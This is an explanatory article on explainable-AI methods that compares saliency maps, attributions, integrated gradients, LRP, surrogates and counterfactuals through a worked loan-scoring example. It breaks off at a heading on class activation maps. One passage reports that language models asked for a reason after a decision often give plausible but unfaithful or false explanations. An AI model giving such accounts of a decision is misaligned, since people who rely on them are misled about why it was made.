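# Types of machine-learning explanations: marked or altered inputs and aggregate statistics

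## What comes out of an explanation method

Machine-learning models turn data into predictions, such as whether an X-ray shows fluid around a lung or whether a borrower will repay. An explanation method is a procedure for showing a person why a model made a particular prediction, or how the model behaves in general. The field that studies these methods is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning, and many authors use the two names interchangeably. People need these methods largely because of the models' size. Christoph Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, that one prediction by a neural network can take millions of multiplications. Nobody can follow an input through all of them.

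For the purposes of explanation, a trained model is a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns an output *f(x)*. The input consists of *features*, the separate pieces of information the model receives, such as an income figure, a pixel or a word. In the simplest case, the output is a single number, the *score*. A bank or a hospital usually wants a yes or a no, so it compares the score with a threshold to reach a *decision*.

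These explanation methods work on a trained model *f* and don't change it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued for treating *f* as a black box. The explainer feeds it inputs and looks only at the outputs, so the same method works on any model. Other methods use the inside of the model, for instance its gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes. Both kinds of method have to produce something that a person can look at.

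*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation, in terms people can understand, of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour. Many kinds of output fit this definition. One family consists of inputs that are edited or marked, as in heat maps and highlighted text. Another consists of aggregate statistics, such as importance rankings and effect curves.

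### Marked inputs and statistics

*Input augmentation* returns the original input with something added or changed. The course page *Explainability* gives the example of a model that predicts pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from a chest X-ray. A saliency map overlays colour on the X-ray to show how much each region contributed to the prediction. With text, the marks are usually highlights, which *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of datasets of explanations, defines as the subset of words, phrases or sentences that explain a prediction. Input augmentation also includes altered inputs, such as a copy of a refused loan application with one entry edited so that the model would approve it.

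An *aggregate statistic* is a number, table or curve computed over many inputs. A familiar example is a ranking of features by importance. A lender might run its model on ten thousand past applications and get a list with income at the top, loan length next and postcode near the bottom. The list doesn't include any individual applicant. One common way to produce such a list is permutation feature importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the applicants and measures how much the model's error grows.

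The two families are mostly easy to tell apart, but one mistake is to judge by how much computing a method uses. According to *Methods Overview*, all methods that treat the model as a black box follow the same steps. They sample data, change something in it, get the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregate the results. These steps can produce either type of explanation. A heat map for one photograph may take thousands of runs of the model on blotted-out copies of it, but the result still describes only that photograph.

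The other mistake is to classify an explanation by how it looks. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a bar chart about a "Mr. Z", whom a predictive-policing model has marked as likely to face arrest. The height of each bar shows the importance of one feature, and race has the tallest bar. The chart looks just like the lender's ranking, but it describes the prediction for one man. It therefore amounts to his record with a number beside each entry, and it belongs with the heat maps.

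Owen Shen's *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, in The Gradient, gives the opposite case, an aggregate statistic that looks like a marked input. Shen trained a linear classifier on images of handwritten digits, arranged its weights in the shape of an image and coloured them. The weights for the digit 0 form a rough ring with a blank middle, which looks like a marked-up picture of a zero. But they don't describe any particular zero. Shen says they show importance in aggregate, over the entire input space. He then computes a gradient image for one handwritten 3 and shows that another 3 gives a different image. The weights are an aggregate statistic and the gradient image is a marked input, because the type depends on whether the result describes many inputs or one.

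Input augmentation, in the sense used for explanations, happens after training, to an input that somebody wants to understand, and leaves the model unchanged. *Data augmentation* is a separate technique that changes the model during training. Engineers add altered copies of the training examples, such as flipped or cropped photographs, so that the model learns to cope with more variety.

### The loan model

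With a real model, nobody knows in advance what the right explanation is. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast this with measuring a model's predictions, where test data comes with the true labels and one simply counts the errors. There is no such answer key for explanations. A model small enough to work out by hand gets round the difficulty, since anyone can check what an explanation ought to contain. The following invented one scores loan applications from three features:

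- *a* is 1 if the applicant has a high income and 0 otherwise.
- *t* is +1 for a long loan and −1 for a short one.
- *e* is +1 if the applicant is employed and −1 if self-employed.

The formula is

score = 50 + 20*a* + 15*te*

and the lender approves at 60 or more. The last term multiplies loan length by employment. It adds 15 points when the two have the same sign, as with an employed applicant who wants a long loan or a self-employed applicant who wants a short one, and it takes 15 points away when they differ. Only eight different applicants are possible. Suppose that all eight are equally common.

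| Income | Loan | Employment | *a* | *t* | *e* | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Long | Employed | 0 | +1 | +1 | 65 | Approve |
| Low | Long | Self-employed | 0 | +1 | −1 | 35 | Refuse |
| Low | Short | Employed | 0 | −1 | +1 | 35 | Refuse |
| Low | Short | Self-employed | 0 | −1 | −1 | 65 | Approve |
| High | Long | Employed | 1 | +1 | +1 | 85 | Approve |
| High | Long | Self-employed | 1 | +1 | −1 | 55 | Refuse |
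| High | Short | Employed | 1 | −1 | +1 | 55 | Refuse |
| High | Short | Self-employed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 85 | Approve |

For applicants with a low income, the score is 65 when *t* = *e* and 35 otherwise. For those with a high income, it is 85 and 55 respectively. The mean over all eight applicants is 60, which happens to equal the threshold.

The running example is a loan applicant who has a low income, is self-employed and wants a long loan. The applicant's score is 35, and the lender refuses the loan. Every form of explanation discussed from here on is applied to this case.

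A high income adds 20 points to the score whatever the other features are, but it never changes a decision. Applicants clear the threshold if *t* = *e* and miss it otherwise, whatever their income. Income therefore matters to the score but not to the decision, and an explanation that leaves unclear which of the two it concerns will mislead some readers.

All eight combinations are equally common in this example, so changing any feature of any applicant produces another ordinary applicant. In real data, features tend to depend on each other. Molnar and colleagues warn that shuffling one such feature on its own creates combinations that were absent from the training data and will probably never occur in use, which can make the resulting explanation misleading.

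### The remaining terms

A *local* explanation concerns one prediction, such as why the lender refused our applicant, while a *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a set of inputs, such as how loan length affects scores across all eight applicants. The same statistic computed for only the four low-income applicants would still be global in this sense, though *Methods Overview* has the more exact terms "group-wise" and "regional" for it. Marked and altered inputs are usually local explanations, and aggregate statistics are usually global.

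An *attribution* is a number attached to each part of one input, representing its share in the model's output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a popular method that gives every feature an importance value for a particular prediction. In a model that only adds up weighted features, each feature's attribution is its value times its weight, optionally minus the average of that product over the data. The loan model is harder because our applicant loses 15 points through the term *te*, which depends on loan length and employment together. The formula doesn't determine how to divide those points between the two features, so an attribution method needs its own rule for doing so.

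Statisticians call such a case an *interaction*, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Switching from a short loan to a long one raises an employed applicant's score by 30 but lowers a self-employed applicant's score by 30, so loan length has no single effect on the score. Murdoch and colleagues say interactions are why importance scores for single predictions can be much more informative than importance scores for a whole dataset. A feature's importance can vary from case to case, and a single figure for the dataset can't show that variation.

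Attributions also need a *baseline*, a reference input or replacement value for measuring a feature's influence. Our applicant's score of 35 is 25 points below the mean of all eight applicants (60), 15 below the mean of low-income applicants (50), and 30 below the score of someone identical except for being employed (65). Each gap calls for a different explanation. An explanation of the first gap includes the effect of low income, while an explanation of the second leaves income out because everyone in that group has the same income. Molnar's *Methods Overview* counts this flexibility as an advantage of attribution methods that work with a reference dataset, because the user can swap in another subset of the data to ask a different question. Readers need to know which baseline was used, though, because a bar chart of attributions is nearly impossible to interpret without it.

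*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes or does. Nauta and colleagues call it "correctness", and Murdoch and colleagues call it "descriptive accuracy". Murdoch and colleagues distinguish it from predictive accuracy, the fit between the model and the world, because a model can learn the wrong thing from the data, and an explanation can then misrepresent what the model learned.

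Faithfulness is also different from plausibility. Suppose a clerk tells our applicant that the lender refused the loan because of the low income. Most people would believe this explanation, since lenders do care about income, but the explanation is false. With a high income, the applicant would have scored 55 and still been refused.

An explanation can also look wrong and still describe the model accurately. Murdoch and colleagues recount a well-known medical case in which researchers fitted a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who was likely to die. The model was of a type that breaks up into separate curves a person can inspect, and the researchers found that in it, asthma lowered the risk of death. Doctors would find that absurd, but it was faithful to the model, which had picked up a real pattern in the records. The patients with asthma had received aggressive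 care, and the care had worked. If the researchers had rejected the explanation because it looked wrong, they would have kept a model that gave asthma patients low priority for care.

### Where the division comes from

Aggregate statistics are a much older type of explanation than marked or altered inputs. Molnar and colleagues trace them to linear regression, which Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet were using early in the nineteenth century; a regression weight already summarizes a feature's effect over all the data. Within machine learning, they consider the importance measure that Leo Breiman built into random forests in 2001 a milestone. Random forests combine many decision trees. Marked inputs come more from work on neural networks. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) credits Simonyan's 2013 work with the first explanation technique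 based on the gradient of the output with respect to the input features. Interest in the whole field rose sharply around 2015, judging by web searches and the number of papers.

Sorting explanations into these two families is a working convenience that does not come from any single author. The closest published scheme is that of Murdoch and colleagues, who divide explanations of an already trained model into prediction-level and dataset-level ones. Heat maps fall under the first heading and importance across a dataset under the second, but the scheme sorts by scope, and the form of the output differs only as a result. Nauta and colleagues do sort by form. Their fourteen types include the heat map, the feature plot and "localization", which means marks that are either on or off, such as a box drawn around part of an image. But their type "feature importance" covers any set of relevance scores,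 whether for one input or for a thousand. An older scheme of Molnar's, in *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, also sorted by what a method returns, and listed summary statistics and data points separately. Shen's overview, which first appeared in 2020 as a forum post titled *Interpretability in ML*, takes its main division from Zachary Lipton, who separates properties that make a model transparent in itself from what one can learn from it after training. Shen mentions the contrast between his two digit pictures only in passing.

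Many explanations belong to neither family, such as a decision tree that imitates a complicated model or a justification in plain English. Still, the two families cover much of what researchers produce. Among 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, Nauta and colleagues found that feature importance was the most common type of explanation and that most of the methods explained single predictions.

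The families are also more closely related than their histories suggest. *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (2020) expresses two of the best-known global explanations as averages of local ones. The partial dependence plot, a curve of the average score as one feature changes, is the mean of the curves for individual inputs. SHAP importance is the mean size of a feature's attributions, ignoring their signs. The signs are ignored because in an ordinary average, the 30 points that a long loan adds to one applicant's score would cancel the 30 that it takes from another's.

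## Choosing the form of explanation from the question

Averaging local results can produce a global curve, so someone with a trained model can often provide several forms of explanation. Which form to give depends on what the person asking wants to know, and four choices largely determine the answer.

### Four choices

The form of explanation depends first on whether the question concerns one case or the whole model. Our applicant asks, "Why did I score 35?" A copy of the application with a number beside each entry can answer that. A manager at the bank asks, "Do long loans raise scores?", and needs a statistic or a curve. Swapping the two answers would be misleading. The four applicants with long loans average 60 points, as do the four with short loans. From that statistic, our applicant would wrongly conclude that loan length makes no difference, when a short loan would have brought a score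 of 65. Some questions fall in between. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, mentions a proposal for a "cohort" level between local and global. Among the self-employed, long loans average 45 points and short ones 75, a statistic that does fit our applicant.

The form of explanation also depends on whether the question is about the score or the decision. If the manager asks how much income matters, the answer can differ between the two. High-income applicants average 70 points and low-income applicants 50, yet exactly half of each group gets the loan. For a single applicant, an attribution usually suits a question about the score, such as "Why 35?" A question about the decision, such as "What would have got me the loan?", usually calls for a *counterfactual explanation*, which is a copy of the input, changed as little as possible,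 that gets a different decision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, treat these as separate objectives and warn against reading one as the other. They imagine a team that wants to know whether an image model detects tennis rackets by looking at the players. The team finds the patches of a photograph that would have to change for the model to stop reporting a racket, and shows them as a heat map. In doing so, the team assumes that the patches that changed most also matter most. The same assumption fails for our applicant. Low income accounts for 10 of the 25 missing points, measured from the mean of 60, but the smallest change that reverses the refusal does not involve changing income.

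The third choice is whether to explain the model or the world it describes. The question "Do self-employed people with long loans repay less often?" is about borrowers, so neither a marked application nor a curve of the loan model's scores can answer it. The model's formula takes 15 points off such applicants whether or not they are worse borrowers. A table of default rates from the repayment records would answer the question, and computing it doesn't require the model. Anyone who missed this distinction in the pneumonia case would have concluded that asthma protects people.

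Some questions, such as "Why is the pass mark 60?", concern neither the model nor the borrowers. The function *f* outputs only a score, and somebody at the bank chose the threshold. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) puts explanations that justify the use of a model in its social setting in a separate category, "Role-explanations". A heat map can't provide that justification, so the bank would have to give its reasons in a document.

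Finally, the choice depends on access to the model. Someone who has the formula can answer "Does the model combine loan length with employment?" by finding the term 15*te. Someone without it has to submit applications, and the scores of the four low-income applicants are enough to show that the model does. Eight queries cover every possible applicant, but with thirty yes-or-no features there would be over a billion, and any explanation would have to rest on a sample. Weights and gradient maps require access to the internals, while altered inputs and most aggregate statistics need only outputs. The kind of output also matters, because someone who saw only the loan model's approvals and refusals would find no effect of income.

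### Schemes that sort by output

Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2019) turned a similar series of choices into a small decision tree in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, published alongside AI Explainability 360, a free toolkit with eight explanation methods. The user first chooses between a static and an interactive explanation, then between explaining the data and the model, and then between a local and a global explanation. Another branch separates models that are understandable as they are from those that need an extra method after training. The last choice is the form of the output. A local explanation can consist of "samples" (other cases) or "features", and a global one can be a simpler stand-in model or a visualisation.

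Arya and colleagues apply the tree to a bank. A loan officer who wants to check the model's approval of a customer called Alice reaches samples, meaning similar people whom the bank also approved. Bob, whose application failed, wants to know what he could change and reaches features. An executive who wants to know whether the model is generally reasonable gets a simpler stand-in model. The tree works well for these three, but it doesn't separate questions about the score from questions about the decision. Heat maps, attributions and counterfactual explanations are all at the leaf Bob reaches. A customer who only wanted to understand his score would reach the same leaf, and somebody would still have to choose between two explanations that conflict about income in the loan model.

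Molnar's older scheme, in *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, sorts by output more directly. It lists five kinds of result:

- a summary statistic for each feature, such as the 20-point gap between the average scores of high-income and low-income applicants;
- a visualisation of such a summary, which for some curves is the only sensible way to present it;
- model internals, such as the numbers 50, 20 and 15 in the loan formula;
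- a data point, such as our applicant with a short loan;
- an interpretable model that approximates the original.

Molnar acknowledges that his categories overlap, since the weights of a linear model are both internals and summary statistics. The 20 in the loan formula, for example, is both a coefficient and a gap between averages. He also treats scope as a separate criterion, so Mr. Z's bar chart and the lender's ranking of ten thousand applications would both count as feature summaries.

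Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, reviewed more than 200 articles and sorted the methods into numerical, rule-based, textual, visual and mixed. They say no published survey had considered output format, which can't be right, given Molnar's list. Their formats are closer to media than to types of content, so they put two methods that both return altered inputs in different categories. They classify Feature Tweaking, which computes how far an input would have to shift to land in another class, as numerical. They classify another method, which finds the smallest change to an image that makes a model confidently wrong, as visual. The visual category also includes both a heat map of one photograph and curves averaged over a whole dataset.

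In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) merged more than 50 existing surveys into a taxonomy with three parts: the problem, the "explanator" that produces the explanation, and the metrics for judging it. Output form is one detail within the explanator. They intend the taxonomy as a collection of traits for matching a method to a use, so a method can have many traits and doesn't have to fit a single category.

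*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) presents the broadest framework, with six components: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality, and the channel for communicating with the user. It also includes a bank of 112 questions that different users might ask. Both of our families fall almost entirely within the model's output component. The paper describes engineers who hand over a ranking of influential variables and consider that a sufficient explanation. The decision-makers want to know how a prediction would change under a feasible intervention and whether they can trust the data sources, and they can learn neither from a ranking, even a faithful one.

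### Does the output belong to the method?

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten taxonomies and found each of them redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. He objects to sorting methods by output because one method can have many outputs. His main example is LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex model's outputs around a single input. Its users can present the result as coefficients, rules, pictures or aggregate statistics.

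The loan model shows how easily one procedure can produce both marked inputs and aggregate statistics. Our applicant scores 35, and the three people who each differ from the applicant in one feature score 55, 65 and 65. A linear model fitted to these four cases starts at 35 and adds 20 for a high income, 30 for a short loan and 30 for being employed. The bank can print these three coefficients, draw them as bars, or use them to shade the entries on the application form. If it repeats the exercise for all eight applicants and averages the absolute values of the coefficients, it gets 20, 30 and 30 again, now as a global statistic.

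A scheme that assigns each method to one type of output will misclassify some methods. LIME belongs under two headings in Molnar's list because it returns an interpretable model made up only of feature summaries. Søgaard finds a related confusion in a 2020 taxonomy by Zhang and colleagues, which lists "hidden semantics", a part of the model, alongside "rules" and "examples", which are ways of presenting an explanation.

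He also checked whether the taxonomies agree with each other. Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and the taxonomies classified four of them differently. This isn't evidence against output form specifically, because the labels he compared were whether a method is local or global, and whether it is built into the model or added afterwards. Of the common distinctions, he keeps only local versus global.

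His own scheme crosses it with the direction of computation. A *forward pass* is the ordinary run from input to output. A *backward pass* sends gradients or relevance scores from the output back towards the input. Søgaard calls a method backward if it contains a backward pass, and forward otherwise. He calls it global if it fits parameters by minimising some error over a sample of data, and local otherwise. This gives four cells:

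| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each word; LIME | Gradients; relevance scores traced back layer by layer |
| Global | Small classifiers trained to read a property off a network's internal state; simpler models trained to imitate a complex one | Pruning a network's connections; networks with binary weights |

Such a grid lets readers reason about whole cells of methods at once. Søgaard observes that local backward methods always return attributions. He also argues that no method in one cell can be mathematically equivalent to a method in another, so anyone looking for duplicates only has to compare methods within a cell. More contentiously, he concludes that local methods can't be unfaithful and that anyone can aggregate their results into statistics about the model.

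Søgaard puts LIME in the wrong cell. He lists it as local and says his definition makes this clear, but LIME fits the parameters of a linear model by minimising an error, and he gives linear approximation as an example of the kind of fitting that makes a method global. He also remarks that global methods typically need a representative sample of data, whereas local methods work on a single input. LIME could count as local on that basis, because it needs only one input and generates the neighbours itself. But then the distinction depends on the representative sample, and the definition ought to mention it.

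He makes a similar slip about training examples. He argues that explanations in terms of training examples are necessarily local, and challenges the reader to name a global method that gives them. But his own list of global methods includes TracIn, which estimates the influence of training examples. He published *Explainable Natural Language Processing* the same year, and according to Chrysostomou's review, the book lists finding influential examples among both the global and the local methods.

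These small errors can be fixed. A more serious problem is that his grid doesn't help our applicant, who will see the output but never a forward pass. Speith argues generally for sorting explanations by result. People who develop methods want to know how the existing ones work, so a scheme based on that suits them. People choosing a method for an application usually know what kind of explanation its users need, and they can start from there. Søgaard seems to agree when it comes to evaluation, where he classifies explanations by form. Chrysostomou reports that the book's chapter on evaluation divides them into heat maps and other extracts, concepts, training examples, and visualisations of the model, and associates each with different tests.

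The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because one method can produce different forms of explanation, while the form of a finished explanation is fixed. It makes sense to sort methods by how they compute and explanations by what they look like, and to choose the form of explanation before the method.

But readers can't tell what an explanation means from its form alone. Chen and colleagues give the example of people who mistake SHAP values for the coefficients of a local linear model. SHAP splits our applicant's 25-point shortfall into 10 for income and 7.5 each for loan length and employment, while the linear fit above gave 20, 30 and 30. A bar chart of the SHAP values would therefore rank income first, and a bar chart of the linear fit would rank it last. Both are right, because the SHAP chart divides up the applicant's gap from the average and the other shows the effect of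 changing one entry. For much the same reason, Yao objects to sorting explanations by descriptive traits such as output format, and prefers to sort them by what they allow someone to change.

### Explaining with training examples

One kind of explanation points to other cases instead of marking the input or summarising the model. If the bank had fitted its formula to past loans, it could ask which of them had the most *influence* on our applicant's score, meaning that the score would change most if the bank left them out and fitted the formula again. A few badly recorded loans might have caused the 15-point penalty. The bank could also ask which loans had the most influence on the model as a whole. Chen and colleagues note that researchers test such methods by checking whether the methods can find corrupted records in the training data.

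Similar cases look the same on the page as examples the model learned from, but Alice's loan officer sees customers who resemble her, and the model may have learned nothing from them. Resemblance can also mislead. Three possible applicants each differ from our refused applicant in one feature, and the model approves two of them. A loan officer who saw all three might suspect that the refusal was a mistake. If the officer asks only for similar people with the same outcome, as in Alice's case, the only one left is a self-employed applicant with a high income who wants a long loan. This is a good explanation because it shows that more income would not have helped. Both displays use the same data, but the officer will draw a different conclusion depending on which neighbours are shown.

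Examples also have to be readable. Molnar points out that returning a data point works well for images and texts but less well for tables with hundreds of features, where the reader would see a long row of numbers with no indication of which ones to look at.

### Rules and surrogate trees

A *surrogate model* is a simple model, often a decision tree or a list of rules, trained to imitate a complex one. Vilone and Longo quote a rule extracted from a tumour classifier: a mass is benign if cell size is at most 3, bare nuclei at most 1 and normal nucleoli at most 7. For the loan model, two rules are enough: approve a long loan if the applicant is employed, and approve a short loan if the applicant is self-employed. All other applications are refused. These rules reproduce all eight decisions without using income. Few explanations of the loan model are as good, and a heat map or ranking could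 not easily show that approval depends on loan length and employment in combination.

Finding such rules automatically is harder than checking them. Tree-growing algorithms usually add one split at a time, choosing the one that reduces error most. If the bank grows a tree on the loan model's decisions, no first split helps, because every feature divides the applicants into two groups, and half of each group gets the loan. An algorithm that stops when no split reduces error would return no tree. If the bank uses the model's scores instead, the first split is on income, because only income divides the applicants into groups with different average scores. A tree that stopped there would explain the model using only income, even though income is the one feature that never changes a decision.

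A surrogate should therefore come with a measure of how well it imitates the original. Chen and colleagues suggest counting how many data points the explanation applies to if the surrogate covers the whole model, and checking its predictions on nearby cases if it is fitted around a single case. The linear fit around our applicant matches the model exactly on the four cases used to fit it. But for a low-income, employed applicant who wants a short loan, it predicts 95, while the model gives 35.

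Vilone and Longo consider rules intuitive for people in general, while Speith thinks surrogate models are for readers with a solid background in machine learning who know how to probe them. Who can use these explanations probably depends on their size. The two loan rules are easy to follow, but a tree with hundreds of branches can be as hard to understand as the model it explains.

### Reasons in plain language

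Written explanations are older than most of the methods here. Mycin, an expert system from 1975, answered questions about its reasoning in English by looking up the if-then rules it had used. Its answers matched its reasoning because it reasoned with those same rules. A neural network has no such list of rules, so a written explanation of its output has to be produced another way.

Explanations can be learned from people. TED, a method in IBM's toolkit, trains on past decisions together with the explanations that loan officers wrote for them. For a new applicant, it predicts both a decision and an explanation in the officers' own language. Loan officers may well like this, but because the explanation is learned from what officers wrote about similar cases, it can match what an officer would write without describing how the model reached its decision.

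Written explanations now usually come from a language model prompted for a reason after the decision. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such explanations tend to favour plausibility over faithfulness. It cites research in which the explanations were inconsistent or factually wrong, and other work in which explanations made people rely too heavily on an AI system. The paper proposes a classification and reports no experiment, and the studies it cites on these failings date from 2020 to 2024. It therefore gives a reason to distrust fluent explanations in general, but is weaker evidence about how often the newest models give false ones.

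A language model that receives only the application and the word "refused", without the loan model's formula, could give a false reason for the decision. It would probably cite low income, the same mistake the clerk made. The text doesn't show whether the reason came from a guess or a calculation, but a reason that names a feature can be tested, and changing the income on the application shows that this one is false.

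The six-component 2025 framework proposes a safer arrangement, in which a language model runs explanation tools and puts their results into words for each user. The wording can still mislead. A careless summary of our applicant's SHAP values would say that income was the biggest factor, which is true of the score but would lead the applicant to look for a better-paid job.

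## Marking the parts of an input that mattered

A heat map made from a model's internals is at least a calculation on that model, whereas a language model's written reason may be a guess. The calculation assigns a number to each part of the input, and a program then shows the numbers as colours or highlights. Methods differ in how they calculate the numbers, and they produce several different sets for our refused applicant.

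### Gradients

The simplest method takes the gradient of the score with respect to each feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to image classifiers. In a linear model, the size of each weight shows how much the matching pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one photograph, and the weights of that function are the gradients. One backward pass computes all of them. A colour photograph has three gradients per pixel, one for each colour channel, and the resulting map shows the largest absolute value. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore move the score a lot, up or down.

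Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object the network had recognised. They turned their maps into boxes around objects and entered a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. With five guesses per photograph, they had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That was respectable, since their network had learned only from image labels, not from boxes. Before drawing the boxes, they had to spread each map outwards to areas of similar colour, because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

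The gradient of the loan model is (20, 15*e*, 15*t*), in the order income, loan length, employment. For our applicant, with *a* = 0, *t* = +1 and *e* = −1, the gradient is (20, −15, +15). Income has the largest gradient, but only because of how the lender coded the features. Switching from low to high income changes *a* by one, while switching from a long loan to a short one changes *t* by two and the score by 30. If the lender had coded loan length as 0 or 1, its gradient would be −30, larger in size than income's. This problem affects tables of ages and salaries but not photographs, because pixels all share one scale.

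A gradient can also be zero for a feature that mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only reason the output is 1. The loan decision flips at 60 points and is flat everywhere else, so all three of its gradients are zero for our applicant. This is why gradient maps usually explain the score rather than the decision.

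A common variant multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which in a linear model gives weight times value. Our applicant gets (0, −15, −15), and income drops from first place to last. Income gets 0 because the lender coded low income as 0. If the lender had coded low income as 1 and high income as 0, and kept everyone's scores the same, income would have received −20.

The numbers also add up to −30, even though the mismatch between loan length and employment lowers the applicant's score by only 15 points. Gradient times input assigns the full penalty to each feature, because setting either to zero would cancel it.

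### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed *integrated gradients* to deal with flat regions and make the totals come out right. The method starts at a baseline *x′* and moves in a straight line to the actual input *x*. It averages each feature's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that feature has moved:

IG*ᵢ*(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* d*α*

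Here *α* is the fraction of the path from baseline to input that has been covered. In practice, a program averages the gradient over 20 to 300 points along the path. The attributions add up to *f(x)* − *f(x′)*, the change in output between baseline and input. This property is called *completeness*. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the whole change in output.

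At the baseline (0.5, 0, 0), the midpoint of every feature, the loan formula gives 60. Income has a constant gradient of 20 along the line and falls by half a unit, so it gets −10. The gradient for loan length is 15*e*, which falls steadily from 0 to −15 as *e* goes from 0 to −1. It averages −7.5, and *t* rises by one, so loan length gets −7.5. Employment also gets −7.5, by the same reasoning with the signs reversed. The total is −25, the difference between the applicant's score of 35 and the baseline's 60, and the three numbers match the applicant's SHAP values.

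With the baseline (0, 0, 0), which scores 50, the result is (0, −7.5, −7.5). Income now gets zero because the applicant's income is the same as the baseline's. The result from the first baseline explains why the applicant scored less than the average applicant, and the result from the second explains why they scored less than the average applicant with a low income. In general, income gets −20 times its value in the baseline, so whoever picks the baseline decides whether income counts. The usual baseline for photographs is a black image, so black pixels always get zero, even when they show a black beetle that the model has recognised.

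Both loan baselines are also impossible applicants, since no loan is halfway between long and short. The method depends on the formula's values between the real cases, so two models that give every possible applicant the same score can produce different marks. For example, if the lender replaced 20*a* with 20*a*², all eight applicants would keep their scores, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. But our applicant's gradient for income would drop from 20 to 0, and the attribution from the midpoint would shrink from −10 to −5.

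Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method by listing properties that any attribution should have, because they could think of no empirical test that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the input. Completeness alone doesn't determine how to divide the total among the features. If the path from (0, 0, 0) changes loan length first and employment second, employment gets all of the −15. If the order is reversed, loan length gets all of it. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike.

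Averaging over all the orders, as SHAP does, also treats interchangeable features alike, and it gives the same answer for the loan model. But the two methods can disagree. If the output is the smaller of two numbers, and the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while averaging gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

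### Relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, starts with the model's output and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share, called relevance, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If unit *i* sends *zᵢwᵢⱼ* to unit *j*, whose total is *zⱼ*, then

*Rᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* (*zᵢwᵢⱼ* / *zⱼ*) × *Rⱼ*

with a tiny number added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the network's constants absorb. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) gives this as an advantage over gradients, which can shrink or explode on their way through a deep network.

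The loan model can be written as a small network in which one layer multiplies loan length *t* by employment *e* and the next adds everything up. LRP divides the output of 35 into 50 for the constant, 0 for income and −15 for the product. It needs another rule to pass the −15 back through the multiplication. One rule gives half to each factor, so loan length and employment get −7.5 each. Another treats one factor as a fixed switch and gives everything to the other. If employment is the switch, loan length gets −15 and employment gets 0, so our applicant would learn nothing about how self-employment affected the result.

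| Method | Income | Loan length | Employment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +20 | −15 | +15 | no meaning |
| Gradient times input | 0 | −15 | −15 | −30 |
| Integrated gradients from (0.5, 0, 0) | −10 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −25 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −15 |
| LRP, product split in half | 0 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −15 |
| LRP, employment as a switch | 0 | −15 | 0 | −15 |

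Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Under the switch rule, for example, the attribution would move from one feature to the other depending on whether the product was built as loan length scaled by employment or employment scaled by loan length. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the same objection and notes that SHAP does not have this problem.

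This is a serious fault if the explanation is meant to describe how outputs depend on inputs. It may matter less if the aim is to show how one particular network reaches its answer, since two networks with different workings should arguably have different explanations. But that only partly excuses the fault, because the network itself doesn't split a product in either way.

The early evidence for LRP was also weak on faithfulness, because it mostly supported plausibility. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, observe that the original LRP paper defines an explanation as a sum of terms, one per input dimension, and that most of its experiments show how good the heat maps look.

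### Class activation maps

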